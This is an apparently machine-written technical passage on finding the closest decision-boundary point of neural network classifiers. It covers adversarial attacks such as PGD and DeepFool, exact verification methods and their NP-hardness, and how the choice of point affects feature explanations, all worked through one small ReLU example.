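# Approximating the closest decision boundary point with adversarial attacks: methods, cost and effect on explanations

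## The closest decision boundary point and why explanations use it

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assigned class changes. Several methods for explaining a neural network's predictions start from the boundary point closest to the input, because it marks the smallest change that would have altered the prediction. Finding this point exactly is computationally hard for deep networks, so practitioners approximate it with adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an input that make the classifier assign a different class.

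An input x is a list of numbers called features, such as the pixel values of an image or the fields of a loan application. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Most networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) note in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that this step doesn't change the ranking of the classes. The logits are therefore enough to locate the boundary.

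Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the two logits are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). With more than two classes, the two logits must also be the highest of all classes, since a tie between lower logits doesn't affect the prediction. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) includes this requirement in its definition. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines nearly the same set without mentioning logits, as the points where an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one class to another.

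An adversarial example is a slightly changed version of an input x, written x + d, that the classifier assigns to a different class. Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of d. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the features, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (straight-line distance), and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature. For d = (3, −4), these norms are 7, 5 and 4.

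With c for the class that the network assigns to x, the closest boundary point is x + d for the d that solves this problem:

minimise ‖d‖, subject to f_l(x + d) ≥ f_c(x + d) for some class l other than c, with x + d a valid input.

This is essentially the formulation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. They take c to be the true class, which is also the predicted class because they start from inputs that the network classifies correctly. Here c is the predicted class, because an explanation concerns the prediction whether or not it is correct. The other class only has to score at least as high as c. If it had to score strictly higher, there would be no smallest d, because any d that worked could be made slightly smaller. An input is usually valid if each feature lies within a given range, such as 0 to 1 for pixel values.

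### The linear case

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the closest boundary point exactly. With two classes, A and B, the logit of A minus the logit of B is f(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight per feature, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight. The classifier predicts A where f(x) is positive. The boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general.

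Any two points p and q on the boundary satisfy w·p + b = 0 and w·q + b = 0. Subtracting gives w·(p − q) = 0, so w is perpendicular to every direction along the boundary, which makes it the boundary's normal vector.

Now let x + d lie on the boundary. Then w·d = −(w·x + b). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that |w·d| is at most ‖w‖ ‖d‖ in the l2 norm, and therefore

‖d‖ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Equality holds exactly when d is a multiple of w. The only multiple that reaches the boundary is d = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖², so the closest point lies along the normal, at distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) state this formula in *DeepFool* and build an attack that applies it repeatedly to linear approximations of a network.

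For example, suppose f(x1, x2) = 7 − x1 − 4·x2 and the input is (0, 0). Then w = (−1, −4), f(0, 0) = 7 and ‖w‖ = √17 ≈ 4.12. The distance to the boundary is 7 / 4.12 ≈ 1.70, and the closest boundary point is (7/17)·(1, 4) ≈ (0.41, 1.65). If the validity condition required x2 ≤ 1.5, this point would be invalid, and the closest valid boundary point would be (1, 1.5), at distance 1.80 and no longer in the direction of the normal.

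With more than two classes, there is one hyperplane for each rival class, and the closest boundary point lies on the nearest hyperplane. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the nearest, because the distance to a rival class is the gap in logits divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. For example, a class whose logit is 1 lower, with a weight difference of length 0.5, is 2 units away, while a class whose logit is 2 lower, with a weight difference of length 4, is 0.5 units away.

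### Networks as patchworks of linear regions

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), as their only nonlinearity. Each ReLU unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network is a single linear function. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, define a network's linear regions as a finite set of polytopes (flat-sided cells) that fill the input space, with one linear function on each. One forward pass at x is enough to work out the function that holds around x. This also applies to networks with convolutions and max-pooling, and Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, treat transformers as approximately piecewise linear.

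Where the boundary between two classes passes through a linear region, it is part of a hyperplane. The next region has different weights, so the boundary there has a different normal. According to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020), the boundary changes direction only where a unit in an earlier layer switches on or off.

A classifier with a single ReLU unit already shows this:

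f(x1, x2) = 3 − x1 − 4·max(0, x2 − 1),

with class A where f is positive, class B where it is negative, and (0, 0) as the input to explain. The unit switches at x2 = 1. Below that line f equals 3 − x1, and the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 3, with normal (1, 0). Above it f equals 7 − x1 − 4·x2, the linear classifier of the numerical case, and the boundary is the slanted line x1 + 4·x2 = 7, with normal (1, 4). The two pieces meet at (3, 1). The nearest point on the vertical piece is (3, 0), at distance 3. The nearest point on the slanted piece is (0.41, 1.65), at distance 1.70, and since it does lie above x2 = 1, it is a genuine boundary point and the closest one.

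So the input is in one linear region and its closest boundary point is in another. Croce and colleagues prove that if the boundary computed from the input's own linear function is nearer than the edge of its region, that boundary contains the closest point. Otherwise, the closest point may be elsewhere. In the example, the edge is 1 unit away and the computed boundary is 3 units away, so the guarantee does not apply. We should expect the same in practice, because they find that normally trained networks have small linear regions.

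### What an explanation takes from the closest point

The argument for using the closest point starts with linear classifiers. Changing feature i alone reaches the boundary after a change of |f(x)| / |w_i|, so features with larger absolute weights in the normal need smaller changes to flip the decision. Wang and colleagues argue that the normal is the only vector that faithfully explains a linear classifier's decision. A ReLU network has no single normal, so they propose using the normal of the closest boundary piece instead.

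The obvious alternative is the gradient at the input itself, which lists the rate at which f changes with each feature. In the example, the gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, 0), which gives x2 no importance. Yet raising x2 alone flips the decision at 1.75, while raising x1 alone flips it only at 3. The normal (1, 4) correctly ranks x2 first, but its proportions are less reliable than its order. They imply that x1 would have to change by 7, four times as much as x2. This would be true if the slanted line were the whole boundary, but raising x1 crosses the vertical piece at 3.

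The closest piece of the decision boundary may not warrant special treatment in explanations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is one segment of a surface with many others nearby. Measurements by Paiton and colleagues support this concern. For 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they approximated the closest boundary point, then the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on through dozens of mutually perpendicular directions. The distance grew more slowly than the number of directions, with most of the growth in the first few, and they conclude that the boundary is only marginally farther away across a large subspace. For such images, the closest point may therefore be only slightly closer than the alternatives, yet an explanation based on one of those could rank the features quite differently.

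Explanation methods use the point in three ways:

- Attributions score each feature for its part in the prediction, and boundary-based versions take the scores from the gradient at the closest boundary point.
- Surrogate models are simple models that imitate the classifier near one input; Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, fit a linear one to pairs of points that straddle the boundary segment nearest the input.
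- Counterfactuals present the changed input itself as the explanation, an example of what would have received a different prediction, and *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) defines the ideal one as the input at the smallest l2 distance with a different output.

### An attack gives an upper bound

Adversarial attacks suit all three uses because they also search for the closest decision boundary point. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats finding a counterfactual and finding an adversarial example as the same optimisation problem, differing only in purpose.

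Suppose an attack returns a point x' at distance r from x that the classifier assigns to another class. Because the logits vary continuously, the straight segment from x to x' must cross the decision boundary, so the closest boundary point is at distance r or less. A closer one may lie in a direction the attack did not search. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, therefore treat the output of every attack as an upper bound on the true minimum distance, and they observe that different attacks, or different settings of one attack, may return different solutions for the same input. Croce and Hein found in their experiments that the attacks available at the time sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum distance. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that an attack that finds nothing within a given radius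 does not show that the radius is safe.

In the example, an attack that follows the gradient from (0, 0) increases x1 and leaves x2 unchanged. It might stop at (3.2, 0), which belongs to class B and gives an upper bound of 3.2 on the distance to the boundary. Moving back along the segment to the boundary lowers the bound to 3, at (3, 0), but the true distance is 1.70. Inspecting (3, 0) would not reveal the error. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that the smallest l2 change ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it there. The change to (3, 0) has both properties, and every short step along the boundary from that point leads farther from the input. An explanation based on (3, 0) would use the normal (1, 0) and give x2 no importance.

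### The norm decides which point is closest

The linear formula extends to other norms once Hölder's inequality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. Croce and colleagues give the distance from x to a hyperplane in the lp norm as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For l1 the divisor is the largest absolute weight, and for l-infinity it is the sum of the absolute weights. The closest point also depends on the norm. Under l1 the whole change can go to the feature with the largest absolute weight, under l2 each feature changes in proportion to its weight, and under l-infinity every feature with a nonzero weight changes by the same amount. The results for the example classifier and the input (0, 0) are as follows.

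| Norm | Closest boundary point | Distance in that norm |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | (0, 1.75) | 1.75 |
| l2 | (0.41, 1.65) | 1.70 |
| l-infinity | (1.4, 1.4) | 1.40 |

All three points lie on the slanted piece, so an attribution taken from the normal would be the same in each case. The counterfactuals would differ, since the l1 counterfactual would change only x2 and the l-infinity one would change both features equally. When other pieces of the boundary are nearby, the normal can change as well. If a third class overtook A everywhere to the right of x1 = 1.6, the closest point under l1 and l2 would be (1.6, 0), with normal (1, 0), while under l-infinity it would remain (1.4, 1.4), with normal (1, 4). The explanation would then rank x1 first under l1 and l2, but x2 first under l-infinity. The choice of units can also change the closest point, and with it the explanation, because all three norms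 treat a one-unit change in any feature as equally large.

No single norm suits every purpose. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls the choice of distance an open problem in both fields. For explanations, it recommends distances that account for sparsity, because people can absorb only a few changed features. It links l2 and l-infinity to distributed changes that leave an image looking the same. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a similar split among counterfactual methods, some of which minimise the set of changed features and others the overall distance.

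A small l1 norm does not guarantee a sparse change, though. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l1 budget of three attacks fixed and capped how far any single coordinate (one colour value of one pixel) could move. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, caps of at most 32/255 of the full range preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The median size of the largest single change fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed coordinates nearly tripled. An l1 budget that allows a successful concentrated change thus often allows a successful spread-out one too, so the few features that an uncapped l1 attack changes may not be the only ones that could have flipped the prediction.

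## Finding the exact point, and why it is computationally hard

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. An exact search for the closest boundary point can therefore solve a simple problem in each region and keep the closest point it finds. This takes a few lines of code for the example classifier, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

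### Solving the example region by region

The example classifier, f(x1, x2) = 3 − x1 − 4·max(0, x2 − 1), has two regions, x2 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 1. In the first, the boundary is the vertical piece x1 = 3, and its closest point to the input (0, 0) is (3, 0). In the second, the boundary is the slanted piece x1 + 4·x2 = 7, and its closest point is (0.41, 1.65). The search finds both candidates and keeps (0.41, 1.65) because it is closer to the input.

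Each problem must include the limits on x2. For example, the perpendicular from the input (2.9, 0) to the slanted line meets it at (3.14, 0.97). That point is below x2 = 1, where the slanted line is not part of the boundary, so the closest point on the slanted piece is its endpoint, (3, 1). The formula for linear classifiers does not include these limits, so each region needs a constrained minimisation.

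The same procedure works for any ReLU network. An activation pattern specifies which units are on and which are off. In the region of input space where a given pattern holds, every logit is a linear function of the input, and one linear inequality per unit keeps the search inside that region. Minimising the distance to the boundary with one rival class is then a linear programme for the l1 and l-infinity norms and a convex quadratic programme for l2. Standard algorithms solve both in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

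Finding the exact point is hard because a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n activation patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its solver on networks with 300 units, which allow about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Many of these patterns may not occur for any input. With two features and a single hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a line, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, each with one pattern. But more features allow more regions. A layer that computes max(0, x_i) for each of n features has one region for every combination of signs, or 2^n in total, and image classifiers have thousands of features.

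### The yes-or-no version of the problem

Most hardness proofs and exact solvers address the simpler problem of deciding whether there is a boundary point within distance r of the input, known as robustness verification. Knowing the closest point is enough to solve this problem for every r. Conversely, a method that solves it for any given r can be used to find the distance to the closest point by bisection over r, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*.

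Suppose the distance in the example is known to be between 0 and 4. The answer is yes at r = 2, no at r = 1 and r = 1.5, and yes at r = 1.75, so the distance is between 1.5 and 1.75. Each answer halves the interval, so twelve answers are enough for a tolerance of 0.001 (4/2^12 ≈ 0.00098).

When an exact solver answers yes, it usually also returns an input of another class within the radius. After twelve calls, the last such input is at most 0.001 farther away than the closest boundary point, but it may lie in a completely different direction. If another piece of the boundary were only 0.0005 farther away than the closest one, bisection could return a point beyond that piece, and an explanation based on that point would use the wrong normal.

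### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

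Katz and colleagues claim that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks when the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear. This covers the l1 and l-infinity norms, because linear inequalities can describe the set of points within a given distance in both. Their hardness proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", each with three variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

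With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes each clause as

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

where each q is a variable, or 1 minus the variable if the clause negates it. The result is 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum over m clauses is therefore m exactly when every clause is true.

This only works if the inputs are 0 or 1, and a network also accepts the values in between. If every variable is 0.5, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, and the clause counts as true. Every formula would then appear to have a solution. To force each input x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues add the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), with a very small ε, and require its value to be between 0 and ε. But *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including x = 0.5, where the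 expression is 0.

Sälzer and Lange repair the proof by requiring |x − 0.5| = 0.5, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. A small rearrangement of their network gives a two-class classifier for which the hard question is the distance to the boundary. For v variables and m clauses, let

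F(x) = v/2 − Σ|x_i − 0.5| + Σ max(0, 1 − s_j(x)),

where the first sum runs over the variables, the second runs over the clauses, and s_j is the sum q1 + q2 + q3 for clause j. The classifier predicts A where F is positive.

At the input with every feature at 0.5, F = v/2. As long as all features stay between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most v/2 and the second is never negative, so F is at least 0. It equals 0 only if every feature is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The l-infinity distance from this input to the boundary is therefore 0.5 if the formula has a solution and more than 0.5 otherwise. A polynomial-time method for computing this distance would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

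The argument extends to l1 and l2 if valid features must lie between 0 and 1, as for pixels, because a valid boundary point then exists only if the formula has a solution, regardless of the norm. The difficulty doesn't depend on unusual weights either. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is still NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

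NP-completeness also requires the problem to be in NP. Katz and colleagues propose the input itself as the short proof of a yes answer, but they do not show that it can be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is known, linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. By the same argument, verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded by a constant, so the hardness comes from the number of possible patterns rather than the geometry within a region.

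Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) show in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that a closely related problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The problem is to find the worst-case perturbation of an input, which is the allowed change that most increases the network's loss (a measure of its prediction error). Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack, searches for an approximate solution.

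Sinha and colleagues also identify an easier variant, which maximises the loss minus γ times the squared distance from the input. If the loss is smooth, which rules out ReLU units, and γ is large enough, this objective has a single peak that gradient ascent finds efficiently. But a large γ also keeps the peak near the input, and the boundary may be farther away, so they claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

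### Approximating the distance is also hard

Many NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that guarantee an answer close to the best one, but Weng and colleagues show a limit on such guarantees for the distance to the closest boundary point. Let r0 be the true distance, and let r be a certified lower bound, a radius within which an algorithm proves there is no boundary point. The approximation ratio is r0/r, and a ratio of 1 would be perfect. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n when distance is measured in the l1 norm, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

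They also state the limit as 0.99 ln n, which is about 9.1 for 10,000 neurons. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so this figure only gives a sense of scale. The proof is a reduction from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. Under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time, they also rule out some algorithms that take more than polynomial but less than exponential time.

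The theorem also rules out a polynomial-time attack that always finds a boundary point at most k times as far away as the closest one, for l1 and for k up to the stated limit. Dividing that point's distance by k would give a valid lower bound with a ratio of at most k, contradicting the theorem. The theorem does not cover l2 or l-infinity.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Hardness results describe the worst case over all networks. The networks in the proofs encode logical formulas or covering problems, and they have little in common with networks trained on photographs or loan applications. Finding the closest point may be much easier for a particular trained network, and the theorems can't be used to estimate how often an attack on it would miss that point. In their tests, Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLU units, which reduced the search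 space by an order of magnitude or more.

The difficulty also depends on how a network represents its function. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes test problems produced by Relusplitter, a tool that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. The decision boundary and the closest point on it stay the same, but exact solvers need more work to find that point.

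### Encoding the search as a mixed-integer programme

Exact methods try to avoid examining the patterns one at a time. A mixed-integer programme combines all of the regional problems into one by adding a variable for each ReLU unit that can only be 0 or 1. Let z be the value that enters the unit and y = max(0, z) the value that leaves it, and suppose that z stays between −M⁻ and M⁺ throughout the search area. Sälzer and Lange give these constraints:

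z = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺(1 − k), s ≤ M⁻k, with k equal to 0 or 1.

If k = 0, then s must be 0, so y = z and the unit is on. If k = 1, then y must be 0 and z = −s is at most 0, so the unit is off.

In the example, z = x2 − 1. The point (3, 0) is on the boundary, so the closest boundary point is at most 3 from (0, 0). The search can therefore be limited to x2 between −3 and 3, which puts z between −4 and 2. The complete problem is to minimise the distance from (0, 0) subject to 3 − x1 − 4y ≤ 0, x2 − 1 = y − s, y ≤ 2(1 − k) and s ≤ 4k, with y and s not negative. Setting k = 1 gives the vertical piece of the boundary and k = 0 gives the slanted piece.

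A general-purpose solver can handle this formulation directly. The objective is linear for l1 and l-infinity and quadratic for l2. Katz and colleagues used a similar encoding with one very large constant instead of the separate limits M⁻ and M⁺. They report that the exponential number of cases also appears in practice, which restricts such encodings to very small networks. Tighter limits help because solvers begin by letting k take any value between 0 and 1, and loose limits make this relaxed problem nearly useless as a guide.

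### Branch and bound

The relaxed problem is the basis of branch and bound, the approach behind the strongest current verifiers. It computes a cheap lower bound on f over the whole search area and divides the area into cases only if the bound is inconclusive. Where z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, Weng and colleagues bound the unit's output from above by a straight line:

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

To test r = 1.5 in the example, note that x2 is between −1.5 and 1.5, so z is between −2.5 and 0.5. The line becomes y ≤ (x2 + 1.5)/6, which gives

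f ≥ 2 − x1 − (2/3)·x2.

The lowest value of the right-hand side within 1.5 of the origin is 2 − 1.5·√(1 + 4/9) ≈ 0.20, so f is positive there and the region contains no boundary point. This proof works without determining whether the unit is on or off.

At r = 1.6, the same calculation gives f ≥ 1.8 − x1 − 0.75·x2, whose lowest value is −0.2. This is inconclusive: f might reach 0, or the line might simply be too loose. The solver now branches on the unit:

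- With the unit off, f = 3 − x1, which is at least 1.4.
- With the unit on, f = 7 − x1 − 4·x2, which is at least 7 − 1.6·√17 ≈ 0.40.

Both values are positive, so there is no boundary point within 1.6 either. At r = 2, the branch with the unit on reaches −1.25 at (0.49, 1.94). This point belongs to class B, so there is a boundary point within 2.

In a deep network, the solver computes such bounds layer by layer, which is called bound propagation. Some units are on for every input within the radius and others are always off, so the solver may need to branch only on the rest. One successful bound can rule out an enormous number of on/off patterns at once, but in the worst case the number of branches is still exponential.

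Katz and colleagues avoid branching in another way, with a solver called Reluplex that extends the simplex method for linear programming. It temporarily allows y to differ from max(0, z), repairs these violations one at a time, and branches on a unit only when repairs are not enough. Ladner and colleagues describe a more recent verifier, α,β-CROWN, which adjusts its bounding lines by gradient ascent, includes the branching decisions in the bounds, and runs on graphics processors.

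### Searching outwards through neighbouring regions

Geometric methods search outwards from the region that contains the input. They keep a list of the region edges and pieces of the decision boundary found so far, and process the entry nearest the input first. If that entry is an edge, the search enters the region on the other side and adds that region's edges and boundary pieces to the list. The search ends when the nearest entry is a piece of the decision boundary.

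In the example, the list initially contains the edge x2 = 1, at distance 1, and the vertical piece of the boundary, at distance 3. The search crosses the edge and adds the slanted piece, at distance 1.70. This is now the nearest entry, so (0.41, 1.65) is the closest boundary point. An unexplored region cannot contain a closer one, because a straight line from the input to that point would cross an even nearer edge, which the search would already have crossed.

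GeoCert, a method of this kind, finds the distance without bisection, but the number of regions it enters can be very large when the boundary is far away compared with the size of the regions. Each region also has many edges, and measuring the distance to an edge requires a constrained minimisation. Fast geometric projections, a related method for a fixed radius, replaces each edge with the infinite hyperplane that contains it, so the simple formula for linear classifiers gives the distance. This distance is never too large, so a proof that there is no boundary point within that radius remains valid. But it may be too small, as with the point (3.14, 0.97) above, and the method can then fail to reach an answer.

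### How far current verifiers reach

Ladner and colleagues compared 13 verification tools on standard hardware. Each test question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that no change within a given radius alters the prediction. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track and left 6% unsolved. This overall figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the questions concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and α,β-CROWN answered all of those. Without them, the unsolved share is 9%. The results vary widely between sets of questions:

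| Networks | Parameters | Input features | Average time limit | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 0% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 0% |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 38.5% |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 15.6% |
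| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 20% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 11.5% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 0% |

Exact verification has become much faster. When Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. Three tools now answer all 186 verification questions about these networks, taking at most about two minutes per question.

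The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGGNet16 set has only 18 questions, and some allow only a single pixel to change. Another set includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two input features, and α,β-CROWN answered every question about them. Although the transformers are far smaller, they are much harder. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but no other tool managed more than 61.5%. A false proof could easily have gone unnoticed, because the organisers of the transformer set had removed most images with known adversarial examples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the competition.

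The unsolved shares for the image networks are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen images, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets leave out images that a basic bound could verify. Ladner and colleagues also report a test without this selection, on six image classifiers with 10,000 questions each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the questions overall, and on 1.3% to 14.3% for individual networks. But these networks had been trained to be easier to verify, so timeouts may well be more common on ordinary networks.

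Finding the closest point takes more computation than answering one of these questions. Twelve bisection steps with a limit of 100 seconds each can take 20 minutes for a single image. The questions also tend to get harder as the steps approach the true distance. Far below it, simple bounds are often enough to rule out a point of another class, and far above it, an attack quickly finds one. If a step runs out of time, the result is only an interval for the distance. The competition's robustness questions also generally give each feature its own range, as the l-infinity norm does, so they provide little information about the l2 distances that many explanation methods use.

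Even an exact answer depends on the computer's arithmetic. Two logits are equal at a boundary point, so a small rounding difference can change which one is higher. Ladner and colleagues had to create a separate category for counterexamples that satisfied the output conditions only to within 0.0001 when the organisers recomputed them.

The competition also provides some evidence of how often attacks miss counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for them with PGD alone. It found 33 on the CIFAR-100 networks, the same number as α,β-CROWN, and 35 on TinyImageNet, where α,β-CROWN found 38. On a set of networks with counterexamples deliberately hidden from such attacks, it found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. PGD thus came close to the best exact tool on trained image classifiers, although it may have missed more counterexamples in the questions that no tool solved. The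 comparison only concerns whether a counterexample exists within a fixed radius, and an attack can find one that is much farther away than the closest.

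## Searching with projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is faster than an exact solver but isn't guaranteed to find the closest boundary point. It moves a point away from the input in small steps that should each bring the network closer to a misclassification, and it pulls the point back whenever it goes beyond a set radius. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, no matter how many linear regions there are. The attack became popular after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to train networks that resist adversarial examples.

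PGD only searches for a misclassified point within a fixed radius. Finding a close boundary point therefore requires running it at several radii and then correcting the result.

### A single step

PGD needs a loss L, a number that rises as the network moves towards a misclassification. The attack tries to make L as large as possible within distance r of the input x. Let u be the current point, g the gradient of L at u, and η the step size. The next point is

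P(u + η·g/‖g‖) for the l2 norm, or P(u + η·sign(g)) for the l-infinity norm,

where sign(g) replaces each component of g with 1, −1 or 0. Both steps have length η in their own norm, and of all steps of that length they would raise L the most if L were linear.

The projection P moves any point outside the ball of radius r around x to the nearest point in the ball. Under l2, it shortens the change without altering its direction, so a point z farther than r from x becomes x + r(z − x)/‖z − x‖. Under l-infinity, it clips each feature to the range from x_i − r to x_i + r. For example, with x = (0, 0) and r = 2, the point (3, 4) becomes (1.2, 1.6) under l2 and (2, 2) under l-infinity. The attack then clips each feature to its valid range, if it has one. This never moves the point farther from x, because x is valid.

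### The loss

The two most common losses are cross-entropy and the difference of logits. Cross-entropy is −log p_c, where p_c is the probability of the predicted class c. The difference of logits is the highest logit among the other classes minus f_c, the logit of c. It is negative while the model still predicts c, zero on the decision boundary and positive beyond it.

Cross-entropy has no fixed value at the decision boundary. If the originally predicted class has probability 0.4 and three other classes have 0.2 each, the loss is 0.92 and the prediction is unchanged. If the original class has 0.45 and a single other class has 0.55, the loss is 0.80, yet the prediction has changed. An attack should therefore check the predicted class at every step instead of relying on the loss.

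The losses also give different search directions when there are several rivals. The gradient of cross-entropy is the sum of p_l(∇f_l − ∇f_c) over all rivals l, so every rival contributes in proportion to its probability. The gradient of the difference of logits depends only on the rival with the highest current logit, whose boundary may not be the nearest. Suppose the two rivals from the earlier example lie in perpendicular directions, B with a logit 1 lower and a boundary 2 away, and C with a logit 2 lower but a boundary only 0.5 away. With a radius of 1, the search using the difference of logits moves towards B and finds no boundary. C is less probable than B, but its logit gap closes eight times as fast, so cross-entropy weights its direction about three times as heavily and the search reaches C.

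*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that PGD with cross-entropy can fail when the network is very confident. The probabilities of all the other classes are then close to 0, and the computer may round the gradient to exactly zero. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3 − x1 − 4·max(0, x2 − 1), multiplying both logits by 100 leaves every prediction and the whole boundary unchanged, but the probability of B at (0, 0) falls to about 5 × 10^−131. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move.

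Croce and Hein tested attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% accuracy on unchanged images. An attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered the accuracy only to 79.7%, because almost every component of the gradient was zero. A similar attack with a different loss lowered it to 41.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant made the cross-entropy attack much more effective.

The loss they propose, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the difference of logits by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all logits by a constant has no effect. It needs at least three classes, so it can't be used for two-class problems such as the example. Across 43 networks trained to resist l-infinity attacks, the plain difference of logits was up to 21% worse than DLR on individual networks and never more than 5% better.

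For l2, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses, but they had few networks to test. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a larger comparison of attacks, suggests that the loss can matter a great deal for l2 too. It scores each attack from 0 to 100% by how close its distances come to the smallest that any tested attack found. On ImageNet, two implementations of the same PGD variant scored 95.9% with DLR and 36.2% with cross-entropy under l2, although other differences in the code may have contributed to the gap. Running both losses is therefore a sensible precaution.

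### From a fixed radius to a distance

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. It seeks the highest loss within the radius, and once it has crossed the decision boundary it usually keeps going until it reaches the surface of the ball. Its result says little about how close the boundary is. Four steps turn it into a search for a nearby boundary point:

1. Run PGD at several radii.
2. Check the predicted class at every point along the way, and keep the closest misclassified one.
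3. Move that point back towards the input until it reaches the boundary.
4. Keep the closest boundary point from all the runs.

A single run at a large radius is not enough to find the closest boundary point, because the loss may be highest beyond a more distant part of the boundary, in a direction where it rises faster. Suppose one rival class's logit is 1 below the predicted class's and gains 2 on it per unit of distance, while another's is 2 below and gains 2.5 in a different direction. Their boundaries are 0.5 and 0.8 away. At radius 5, the first rival's logit can lead by up to 9 and the second's by up to 10.5, so the attack favours the more distant boundary. At radius 0.6, the attack can reach only the first boundary.

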